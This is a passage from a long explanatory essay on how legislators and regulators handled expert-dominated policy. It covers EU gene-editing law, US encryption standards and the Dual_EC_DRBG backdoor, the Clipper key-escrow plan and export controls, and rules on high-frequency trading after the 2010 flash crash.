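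The law's wording explains its poor fit with gene editing better than it explains the delay. The British regulations and the contained-use directive also start from the technique, yet regulators eased their demands on low-risk work without a comparable fight. They could do so through ministers and committees, and the people affected mostly shared the aim of keeping workers safe. Changing the release rules required a majority of the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, who disagreed about much more than safety. According to Verfassungsblog, the most contested question in the latest negotiations was whether companies could patent the plants. Ohne Gentechnik (2026), a German association for GMO-free food, noted that governments gave their approval in April 2026 by a very narrow margin. Legislators had nevertheless been able to tighten the law in 2001 and 2003.

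The law's defenders say the difficulty was not a defect. SAFE (2026), a consumer group, holds that the 2018 judgment settled that these plants are GMOs, and that labelling and traceability protect buyers' right to know what they eat. Breeders and food companies who want to stay GMO-free argue that strict rules matched what customers wanted. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* notes that European farmers have grown almost no modified crops, and by that measure the law worked. In 1992, a European consumer federation also told the Commission that faster procedures could come later for some products, once regulators had experience with full assessments.

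The 1992 letter is a good argument for starting strictly but a weaker defence of what followed. Somebody had to collect the experience and act on it, and according to Verfassungsblog, the Commission did not fulfil its duty to report on the 2001 directive. The defenders have a better case on labels. Scientists cannot detect every edited plant, but inspectors can check paperwork, as they do for organic food, and the new law relies on records for seed. Enforcing this on imports would be difficult when the exporting country keeps no such records.

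People without a technical background can discuss the question sensibly. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on the new techniques. Its members disagreed most about labelling, but they eventually agreed that ingredient lists should show plants made with these techniques separately from older GMOs. The recommendation was not binding, and the legislature did not adopt it.

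England, free of EU law since Brexit, moved faster. A 2023 Act of Parliament exempted "precision-bred" plants from the GMO rules. But in June 2026, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*, the High Court ruled that the government had acted irrationally and unlawfully in removing mandatory labelling and traceability. GMWatch campaigns against modified crops and supported the challenge.

The EU's regulation also faces two lawsuits. Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council in the Court of Justice, and a group led by the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has sued in the General Court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September. If the judges annul the regulation, edited plants will remain under the 2001 directive, and the legislature will have to start again.

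## Who should set encryption standards, and how could outsiders check them?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Designers usually publish the scrambling method and rely on the key for secrecy. Two banks can exchange encrypted payments only if they use the same method, so someone has to choose one and issue it as a standard. Few people can judge the choice, because a weak method looks like a strong one in daily use. The public learns of a weakness only when someone breaks the method and says so, and an intelligence agency that breaks it will keep that secret.

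In the United States, the people best able to judge encryption standards worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's messages and intercepts foreign ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) found that the federal government still had the most expertise in cryptography, although companies and universities had been catching up for two decades. NSA wanted Americans to have strong codes and its targets to use codes it could read, but both groups could use a published standard.

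The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977 for its unclassified data. IBM designed the cipher and consulted NSA, which persuaded the company that a key of 56 bits (binary digits) was long enough. Two Stanford researchers calculated that a $20 million machine could try every such key in a day. IBM and NSA also kept secret their reasons for the tables at the core of the cipher, and many outsiders suspected a trap. Around 1990 two Israeli academics published a new method of attack, and the tables turned out to make the cipher unusually resistant to it. IBM's designers had known the method since the 1970s but, after talking to NSA, had not disclosed it. The critics were right that the key was too short, but it took them thirteen years to learn that their suspicions about the tables were wrong.

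### Reviewing academic papers

NSA could already block patents on cryptographic inventions by obtaining secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. Its orders included one in 1978 against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, which the government withdrew after protests. Stopping a professor from publishing an article was legally much harder because the Constitution protects speech.

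NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, for help. In 1981 its study group recommended that authors send their papers to NSA before publication and consider any changes it requested. Nobody had to take part or accept the changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any restraint would damage research in computing and mathematics.

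The arrangement relied on researchers' goodwill, as the biologists' pause of 1974 had. It let NSA see academic work early but did not let academics see NSA's work, so it did not help anyone outside the agency judge a standard.

### The Computer Security Act of 1987

In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave NSA control over all government computers that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later extended NSA's authority to computers outside government, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC obtained an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the 1984 directive.

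Congress, led by Representative Jack Brooks, took the job away from NSA. The law, U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), divided the work among several bodies:

- *Standards.* The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop standards to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers.
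- *NSA's help.* The bureau had to draw on NSA's guidelines, but only as far as the bureau itself judged them suitable.
- *Binding force.* The secretary of commerce would issue the standards and decide how far they bound federal agencies. The president could overrule the secretary, but had to do so personally, notify two congressional committees and publish the decision.
- *Advice.* A new advisory board would have a chairman and twelve members: four from industry, four independent experts and four federal officials, at least one of them from NSA. It would report to the secretary, the White House budget office, NSA's director and Congress.

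The statute set a framework and named no cipher, so NIST could replace one without returning to Congress. It covered only federal systems and expressly gave no one power to regulate privately owned information, though companies often adopted the federal standards.

The Act left NIST dependent on NSA in practice. NIST could reject NSA's advice, but the Act provided no money for cryptographers to evaluate it. The advisory board could report a problem but not stop a standard. The Act did not require designers to publish the reasons for their designs. It also authorised NIST to "coordinate closely" with NSA and other agencies, so that civilian standards would be compatible with those for secret information.

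### The memorandum of 1989

In March 1989 the directors of NIST and NSA signed a memorandum on carrying out the Computer Security Act. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that it appeared to give NSA much more authority than Congress had intended. The Act let NIST ask NSA for help when it wished, but the memorandum created a joint working group that brought NSA into all of NIST's work on security standards, including research that might lead to one. NSA could delay a project or appeal against it before NIST had proposed a standard. Any presidential veto of a standard had to be published in the *Federal Register*, but a project dropped in the working group left no public record.

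Officials at both agencies rejected this reading. They said that NIST kept its full authority, that NSA only advised, and that the controversy came from "misperceptions". As proof that the relationship worked, they pointed out that nobody had used the Act's procedure for a presidential veto. That is weak evidence, since the procedure would also go unused if the working group had already settled every objection.

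Clinton Brooks, an assistant to NSA's director, offered a better defence of secret consultation. If NSA waited until NIST announced a proposal, he said, the technology would already be out. Unlike an unsafe aircraft part, a published cipher cannot be recalled. Yet if the agencies consult in secret before every proposal, Congress has nothing to supervise. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that two agencies under the same president could balance intelligence against other public interests in a way that outsiders would trust. It suggested that Congress re-examine the agencies' relationship and consider when a technology is important enough that policy on it needs legislation.

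### Twelve years for a digital signature

A digital signature is a number attached to an electronic document that lets a recipient check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. NIST first asked for suitable algorithms in 1982 and approved the Digital Signature Standard in May 1994. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the delay to national security worries about the spread of strong encryption and, later, to patent problems.

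The obvious candidate was RSA, a method that three academics had proposed in 1978 and that commercial products already used. RSA can both sign and encrypt documents, while the algorithm NIST chose can only sign them. That algorithm came from NSA, and the government's patent names David Kravitz, who had worked there, as its inventor. EPIC credits the standard to the joint working group, which also produced the Clipper chip, part of a plan for police access to encrypted calls. The Office of Technology Assessment regarded the standard and the chip as parts of a long-term strategy to slow the general availability of encryption that was hard to break.

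The Act had given NIST the lead, but NSA supplied the design. Public comment still had some effect. NIST's 1991 draft fixed the key length at 512 bits, and NIST raised the limit to 1,024 after cryptographers objected that 512 was too short. Outsiders could win that argument because the draft stated the key length publicly. A minimum key length is a floor like the one in the worked example, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that leaves the key length unchanged. Meanwhile, federal agencies that needed signatures had started looking to RSA products.

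### The open competition of 1997 to 2001

By 1997 the 56-bit key was too short. The next year a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST had already invited anyone in the world to submit a replacement cipher. Each cipher had to support keys of at least 128 bits. Entrants had to publish the whole design, explain their choices, including where any constants came from, and give up royalties if they won.

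Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, and the entrants tried to break one another's. At the first public conference, cryptographers found a serious weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, as soon as its designers had presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and published its reasons. NSA tested how fast the finalists ran on hardware and told NIST that all five were secure enough for unclassified use. On feedback forms at the last conference, 86 people favoured Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and 59 favoured Serpent. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and issued it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

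The Computer Security Act was in force throughout, so it does not explain why people trusted this standard so much more easily than the signature standard. The competition recruited rivals who gained by finding faults, and it required them to publish what they found. NIST had to run a fair contest and follow the specialists' public arguments, but it no longer had to match NSA's expertise. That role is much closer to what a legislator or a generalist official can do.

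Such a contest has limits. This one took almost five years and needed an international community of academic cryptographers that barely existed in 1977. It could also show only that nobody had published a good attack, since an agency with a secret one would not have revealed it. AES has held up since then. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack by an AI model on a cut-down version of the cipher, but it does not affect systems in use.

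### A generator with a hidden key

Computers need random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST issued a standard with four random-number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers). The standard did not explain where P and Q came from.

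At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to produce the next secret number. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that someone who chose the constants and knew a number d for which P = dQ could predict all later output. That person could multiply the output, sQ, by d to get sP, which gives the next secret number. The generator discards a few bits of each output, but a computer can quickly guess them.

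Nobody could tell from P and Q whether anyone knew d, and NIST left the generator in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report that NSA had shaped the generator. Within days NIST advised against using it, and the next revision of the standard removed it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats it as settled that NSA inserted a backdoor, a secret way in for whoever built it.

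Outsiders had found and announced the danger six years before the withdrawal, but NIST had no duty to act on an unproved suspicion. In a competition, that suspicion would have been enough for Dual_EC_DRBG to lose to a rival with explained constants. Dual_EC_DRBG was also far slower than the other three generators in the standard.

By then, a 2002 statute had replaced most of the Computer Security Act of 1987. It left NIST in charge of civilian standards but required it to consult NSA, among others. After the scandal, an outside panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject NSA's advice when necessary. Congress had assumed in 1987 that NIST could already do this.

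### Where the curve constants came from

The backdoor cast doubt on other constants that NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST had adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The procedure for making one starts with an arbitrary number called a seed, scrambles it and uses the result to fix part of the curve. NSA provided the seeds without explanation. Sceptics feared that it had tried seed after seed until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

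In October 2026, an AI model found the origin of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Jerry Solinas of NSA had remembered making them from a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, but they came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*), who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the result with his own version of the procedure.

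Deriving the seeds from the clock makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves NSA far fewer seeds to choose from. The best-known theory of how NSA might have planted a weak curve required about 2^70 possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. Even if NSA could pick any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 usable curves after it, it had only about 2^30 choices, a trillion times too few. Valsorda included the 16 curves in his estimate because about half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why.

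Few specialists had seriously distrusted the curves, but the speculation damaged public confidence in sound cryptography for years. NSA could have prevented it in 2000 with one sentence about the clock. NIST was then requiring that kind of explanation from every entrant in the AES competition.

### The flaws of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

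Official warnings had come out three days earlier. In a notice reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), NSA warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) describes how the labs and the government coordinated to calm the fears that followed.

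Once again only a few organizations have the knowledge, but this time they include two companies as well as the government. They have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an attack before users have switched to safer methods would help criminals and foreign spies. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of the discovery. British officials have confirmed that it exists, and both companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan, an expense that would make little sense if the discovery were a false alarm. The companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods.

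Designers built the newer "post-quantum" encryption to withstand future quantum computers. NIST chose its standards through another open competition, and the December weaknesses do not affect them. But in the same week, Otto reported, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The company found no practical break, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

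NIST is still choosing further signature methods, and one candidate, HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic's model significantly weakened it in July. This can be evidence against open review, because the human experts had missed the flaw, or for it, because anyone could examine the design and NIST had not yet adopted it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that attacks by AI will leave people with more confidence in whatever survives. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), he explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because researchers can share the code and let anyone watch it recover keys. When an attack only makes code-breaking somewhat faster, as with the result on AES, a computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

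## Why did the plan for police access to encrypted messages fail?

Strong encryption protects a drug dealer's calls as well as a bank's payments. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials in the Clinton administration saw three ways to deal with this. They could do nothing and risk losing wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption with a spare key that the police could obtain. They chose the third, called key escrow. Over the next six years they changed its name, the people who would hold the keys and the incentives for using it, but it never won wide acceptance.

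### How the Clipper chip worked

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Manufacturers could build it into devices that scrambled telephone calls. It used Skipjack, a secret cipher with an 80-bit key, much longer than the 56 bits of the government's existing standard. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key. One half of every unit key went to NIST and the other half to a division of the Treasury. A wiretap would then work in five steps:

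1. Two telephones agree on a session key, a number for that call only.
2. Each chip sends a "law enforcement access field". This contains the session key, encrypted with the unit key, and the chip's serial number. The chip encrypts the whole field again with a "family key" that is the same in every chip. No call goes through until both sides have sent valid fields.
3. Agents tapping the line read the serial number with a special processor that holds the family key.
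4. They send the number and proof of their legal authority, normally a court order, to NIST and the Treasury, which each release half of the unit key.
5. The agents join the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Neither agency could decrypt anything alone. But Froomkin (1996) pointed out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that the unit key never changed. Once agents had it, they were technically able to decrypt every later call on that telephone, including the other person's side. Callers had to trust them to stop when the court order expired, because the technology did not enforce the order's limits.

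The public could not examine Skipjack, the Clipper chip's encryption algorithm, but the government let several independent experts with security clearances study it. In a short review, they found no shortcut for breaking it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a weakness in the chip's design that let a user send an access field that passed the chip's check but was useless to the police.

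### A standard without a statute

The administration acted without asking Congress for a law. The president told the attorney general to buy the devices with money from a fund of forfeited assets (White House, 1993). In February 1994 the government issued the design as a federal standard that was voluntary even for federal agencies. The agencies wrote the rules for releasing keys without inviting public comment and, as Froomkin noted, could change those rules at any time. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service advised that year that forcing private users to adopt the chip would require legislation.

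The plan therefore depended on people choosing a telephone that the government could listen to, and a careful criminal could buy a different one. Officials hoped that federal purchases would make the Clipper chip common enough to shrink the market for alternatives. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, including models without Clipper. The National Research Council reported that government customers bought most of the devices that contained only the Clipper chip.

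### Export controls as the lever

Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but they needed a licence to sell it abroad because the State Department listed it as a munition. The department routinely cleared products with keys of up to 40 bits and generally refused longer ones, with exceptions for uses such as banking. No outsider seems to have known why the limit was 40 bits, though Froomkin quotes a view that it came from political compromise.

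The limit also affected Americans, because software companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, and many sold the weak export version everywhere. Windows 95 had no encryption at all. Netscape, which made web browsers, was an exception and offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Congress had delegated the power to control arms exports to the executive, which used it to influence what Americans bought at home. The statute did not let courts review which items the president put on the list of controlled exports.

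Companies objected most to government agencies holding the keys. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold them. Two years later it began using the term "key recovery", stressing that a business might lose its own keys, and it let some organisations keep the spare keys themselves. Opponents called these plans Clipper II and Clipper III.

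New rules in December 1996 let companies export products with keys of any length if the products included key recovery. Companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years, provided they were developing it. The government would renew their licences every six months only if they were making progress (Nunno, 1998, *Encryption Technology*). Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, had already formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Some may have joined more to get export licences than to develop key recovery.

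In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh went further and asked senators to require key recovery in all encryption products made in or imported into the United States. Vice President Al Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change of policy. In September 1998, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports to most of the world.

### A key length that aged

The new 56-bit limit looked generous at first. In January 1997, weeks after the rules came out, Berkeley graduate student Ian Goldberg found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours by using about 250 idle university computers to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 (2^16) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. At Goldberg's pace, finding a 56-bit key would take 3.5 × 65,536 hours, or about 26 years.

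That estimate assumes the searcher is as lucky as Goldberg. Bill Stewart noted on a cryptography mailing list that Goldberg had tried only about 350 billion of a trillion possible keys. With average luck, the 40-bit search would have taken about 5.5 hours and the 56-bit search 41 years.

The calculation also assumes that the searcher's equipment stays the same, and it did not. RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, ran public contests to break keys, on its own RC5 cipher and on the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES):

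| Solved | Key | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | 3.5 hours | About 250 university computers |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES | 96 days | Thousands of linked computers |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | About 250 days | Volunteers' computers |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | 41 days | Volunteers' computers |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | 22 hours 15 minutes | That machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

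The DES times come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999), the civil liberties group that built the machine, and the longer RC5 time from The New York Times (1997). The October 1997 result is the fairest comparison with Goldberg's, since both contests used RC5. That search took about one thirty-eighth of the predicted 26 years, mainly because far more computers took part. In the last contest, the machine and the PCs together tested 245 billion keys a second, enough to try every 56-bit key in 3.4 days. They found the right key after searching about a quarter of them, Tech Monitor reported.

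The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, appears to have merged the last two contests in its January 2001 report *Encryption Technology*. The report dated the 22-hour result to July 1998 and gave its cost as less than $250,000, the price of the purpose-built machine. The mistake did not change the conclusion that 56 bits were too few, but a member of Congress would have had no easy way to spot it.

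In 1999 four senators introduced a bill, S. 798, that would have immediately raised the general export limit to 64 bits. At the speed of the January 1999 search, trying every 64-bit key would have taken about 2.4 years, and searches were quickly getting faster. The bill would also have allowed exports of products using NIST's new Advanced Encryption Standard from 2002. That provision was more likely to last because Congress would not have had to choose the right key length itself.

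### The study Congress ordered

In November 1993, seven months after the Clipper announcement, Congress ordered an independent study of encryption policy by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The study had to cover national security, law enforcement, business and privacy. The law also required NSA to cooperate fully.

Kenneth Dam, of the University of Chicago Law School, chaired a committee of 16. Its members included a retired NSA official, people from Citicorp and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Martin Hellman, one of the Stanford researchers who had attacked the 56-bit key in the 1970s. Thirteen members obtained security clearances and heard classified briefings. They reported that classified material mattered for particular operations but was not needed to debate the general policy, and they wrote no secret version of the report.

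Officials told critics that they would agree if they knew the secrets. In response, people from several sides on a National Research Council committee heard the secret evidence and still agreed on a text. The council conceded that the committee could not know whether an agency had held something back. The committee relied on members' earlier experience inside the agencies and on the agencies' obvious interest in making their best case. Legislators without clearances could at least rely on the members who had heard the evidence.

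The report came out in May 1996. Among its recommendations, the National Research Council advised that:

- no law should ban making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States;
- the executive and Congress should develop policy through open public discussion;
- the government should relax export controls step by step but keep some of them, and make 56-bit products easy to export;
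- the government should try key escrow for its own communications, but not promote it aggressively until someone had experience of running it on a large scale;
- Congress should consider penalties for using encryption with the intent to commit a federal crime, and the police should get money for new technical methods.

The administration allowed some exports of 56-bit encryption seven months later, but tied them to key recovery, which the council had advised it not to push. The council had judged that 56-bit keys met most commercial needs, but the purpose-built machine broke one 26 months later. The council's advice to keep relaxing the controls was more useful than its 56-bit figure.

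### Five versions of one bill

Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act would have loosened export controls. A first version stalled after five House committees considered it in the 1997–98 Congress. He introduced a new version, H.R. 850, in February 1999, and it gained 257 co-sponsors, 39 more than a majority of the House.

Five House committees approved the bill, each with its own amendments. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations versions would have protected Americans' right to use any encryption, barred the government from imposing key escrow and eased exports. The Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have given the president more power to restrict exports. The Commerce version would also have made it a crime to refuse a court order to decrypt, which turned privacy groups against that part of the bill. All five versions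 had reached the Rules Committee, which controls access to the House floor, by 23 July 1999, but it did not act on them. In the Senate, a committee approved S. 798 in June, but the bill got no further.

Two months later, in September 1999, the administration gave way on its own and announced that companies could export encryption of any key length without key recovery. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. After a technical review, firms could sell retail products without a licence to any non-government customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Source code that programmers published free of charge was exempt.

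The Departments of Defense and Justice had opposed the bills to the end. The computer industry was satisfied with the new rules, but the Congressional Research Service noted that privacy groups still wanted a statute because a later administration could reverse a regulation.

### Which explanation fits best?

Companies argued throughout that foreigners would not buy products to which the American government held a key. Jarvis and Martin conclude in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that this argument decided the matter. They asked 55 people involved in the dispute for interviews, and only 11 took part, all recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. Six of the 11 had worked for companies or campaign groups that opposed the policy, so the testimony from the government's side is the most valuable. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the president's committee on encryption, called industry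 "the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls, gave several causes but said that everyone understood "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

Officials seem to have accepted the market argument without testing it. Stewart Baker, who had been NSA's chief lawyer, told the interviewers that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and that nobody would have relied on NSA for market research. He thought a system in which each country held the keys for its own market might have been commercially acceptable. Legislators could not easily evaluate the sales forecasts, and much of the evidence came from interested parties. A trade association, for example, counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993. Supporters of the controls pointed out that such counts did not show how good the products were or how many people used them.

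In 2003, Pednekar-Magal and Shields gave more weight to Congress, arguing that the White House withdrew its plan before the SAFE Act could defeat it. Jarvis and Martin reply that the bill might not have passed and that their interviewees attached little importance to it. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate who had worked for the House Judiciary Committee, remembered a "large middle" in Congress that did not claim to understand the subject. Most members could sign on to a bill that promised sales and privacy without settling the technical dispute.

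Judging by the dates, Congress seems to have played a larger part than the interviews suggest. Jarvis and Martin treat key escrow as finished by about late 1997, but the export rules continued to favour key recovery until September 1999. By then, 257 representatives had signed on to the SAFE Act, and a federal appeals court had ruled against the government.

That ruling came in the case of Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code, the instructions that programmers write, counts as speech under the Constitution. The appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999, and the government asked it to reconsider. Other judges disagreed. One in Washington dismissed a challenge by Phil Karn, whom the State Department had refused permission to export a diskette of code that was already printed in a book anyone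 could take abroad. McConnell recalled no mention of the cases in the policy papers sent to the president, but Richard George, an NSA official, thought they were the main cause. The 2000 rules exempted published source code, which suggests that the cases had some effect by the end.

Foreign and free software mattered mostly because it made the companies' case believable. Pretty Good Privacy, a free program by Philip Zimmermann, spread abroad despite a three-year criminal investigation, but interviewees remembered it as very hard to use. In 1997 a group of cryptographers warned that key recovery would give thieves new ways to reach the data and be very expensive to run. Jarvis and Martin doubt that the warning persuaded officials, who may have been willing to accept some extra risk. But it made it harder for the government to ask for trust on technical grounds.

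The market argument probably mattered most, since the plan needed companies to build the product and customers to choose it. After the plan failed, pressure from Congress and the courts made the export limits harder to keep.

### The wiretap law that passed

Congress had already legislated for police access in October 1994, when it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act requires telephone carriers to make sure their equipment permits lawful interception. A carrier must hand over decrypted calls if it encrypted them itself, but not if the customer did.

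The Act states what the police must be able to obtain but does not let them dictate equipment designs. The law treats carriers that follow a published industry standard as compliant. If the industry writes no standard, or someone thinks the standard is deficient, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can set the requirements by rule. In 1998 the FBI asked the FCC to do this, complaining that the industry's standard gave it too little. The FCC added several capabilities the next year, and a court sent some of them back to the FCC for reconsideration in 2000. In 2005 the FCC extended the Act to broadband and some internet telephone services without a new statute.

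CALEA had easier conditions than Clipper. It covered a limited group of regulated companies that could not lose their American customers to a foreign network, and it authorised $500 million towards their costs. It did not depend on customers choosing to adopt it. Most importantly, Congress left out encryption by customers, which nobody could agree on. The law's survival is therefore not evidence that the same design would have saved key escrow.

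### Later access laws

The issue came up again. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judge's approval, give a communications company a "technical capability notice", which can require the company to keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice. According to Jarvis and Martin, British officials have also suggested silently adding a government listener to encrypted chats.

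Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies order a company to give help it can already provide, and lets the attorney-general order it to build a new capability. No order may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness", but companies and cryptographers have disputed what that phrase covers.

The European Union had imposed no general duty of this kind by the end of 2025. In 2022 the European Commission proposed orders that could have made services scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for images of child abuse. After three years of argument, the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning.

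The British and Australian laws don't specify a key length, chip or key holder, so technical change is less likely to make them obsolete. They give officials wide discretion, and outsiders can hardly check how it is used when the orders are secret. In February 2025, after press reports that Britain had served Apple with such an order, the company stopped offering British users its strongest protection for data stored online.

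## How did Europe and the United States write rules for high-speed trading?

The firms and exchanges that legislators wanted to regulate knew the most about share trading, and regulators often had to ask them for data. This differed from the encryption disputes, in which a government agency knew more than outsiders did.

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, listing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the best offer to buy is at €10.00 and the best offer to sell is at €10.01. A market maker posts both offers and hopes to earn the cent between them. If news makes the share worth €10.03, the market maker has to withdraw the offer to sell at €10.01 before someone accepts it. High-frequency traders do this by computer, often with machines housed next to the exchange's own, and they cancel most of their orders. Many of these cancellations only keep prices up to date. Others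 are part of spoofing, in which a trader places large orders without meaning to trade, so that others misjudge demand, and then cancels them. In the order book, spoofing and ordinary price updates both appear as an order followed by a cancellation.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

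The program was instructed to sell faster as trading volume rose. In a hypothetical case, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If buyers then quickly resold those contracts to one another and volume rose to 40,000, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new investors had arrived who wanted to own them. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts it sold, but by 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts into a falling market.

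The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staff report of 30 September described "two liquidity crises" (quoted in CNNMoney, 2010). A market is liquid when people can trade at once near the current price. Buyers of E-Minis became scarce first. Then many market makers in individual shares widened their prices or withdrew, leaving only placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use. According to extracts that TraderPlanet published, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, and largely recovered within minutes.

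The staff's main lesson was that, in a market under stress, one large automated order that ignores price can set off extreme movements, and that trading programs reacting to one another can quickly drain liquidity. High-frequency traders in shares, like most participants, were net sellers during the fall. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later studied individual E-Mini trades from 6 May and the three previous days and found that fast traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. The fast traders therefore did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but they did not stop it either.

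A minimum life for orders would not have stopped the program that sold without regard to price during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The regulators' report on the crash that year also did not identify Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with spoofing the E-Mini market on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

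### Half a second

The European Parliament's half-second rule targeted the cancellations. According to Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT*, the text Parliament adopted in October 2012 also required exchanges to cope with sudden surges in orders and to have "circuit breakers" that suspend trading. Both requirements became law.

The objection to the half-second rule was that it would expose market makers to losses they could not avoid. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at €10.01 and, a few thousandths of a second later, the share is worth €10.03. A faster trader can buy them all before the market maker is allowed to cancel the offer, and the market maker loses €20. Market makers who expect this will ask for more than a cent between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors will pay it. The rule would have restrained fast traders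 who act as market makers and given those who trade against them a half-second advantage.

The British government had asked academics to assess such proposals. Its Foresight study, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, came out in the same month as the Parliament's vote. The independent academics who wrote for it about minimum order lives all doubted that the rule would help, largely because it favours traders who accept existing offers over those who post them. The study supported circuit breakers and a common policy on tick sizes (minimum price steps). It cautioned that limits on the ratio of orders to trades might curb useful strategies along with manipulative ones, and found little benefit in making firms notify regulators of their algorithms.

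Negotiators dropped the half-second in January 2014, but there is no good evidence that the study persuaded them, since exchanges and trading firms had lobbied for the same result. They kept other measures that the study had doubted. Under the final directive, known as MiFID II:

- a firm that uses high-frequency techniques needs a licence, even if it trades only with its own money;
- firms must test their algorithms, tell regulators that they use them, and supply information about them on request;
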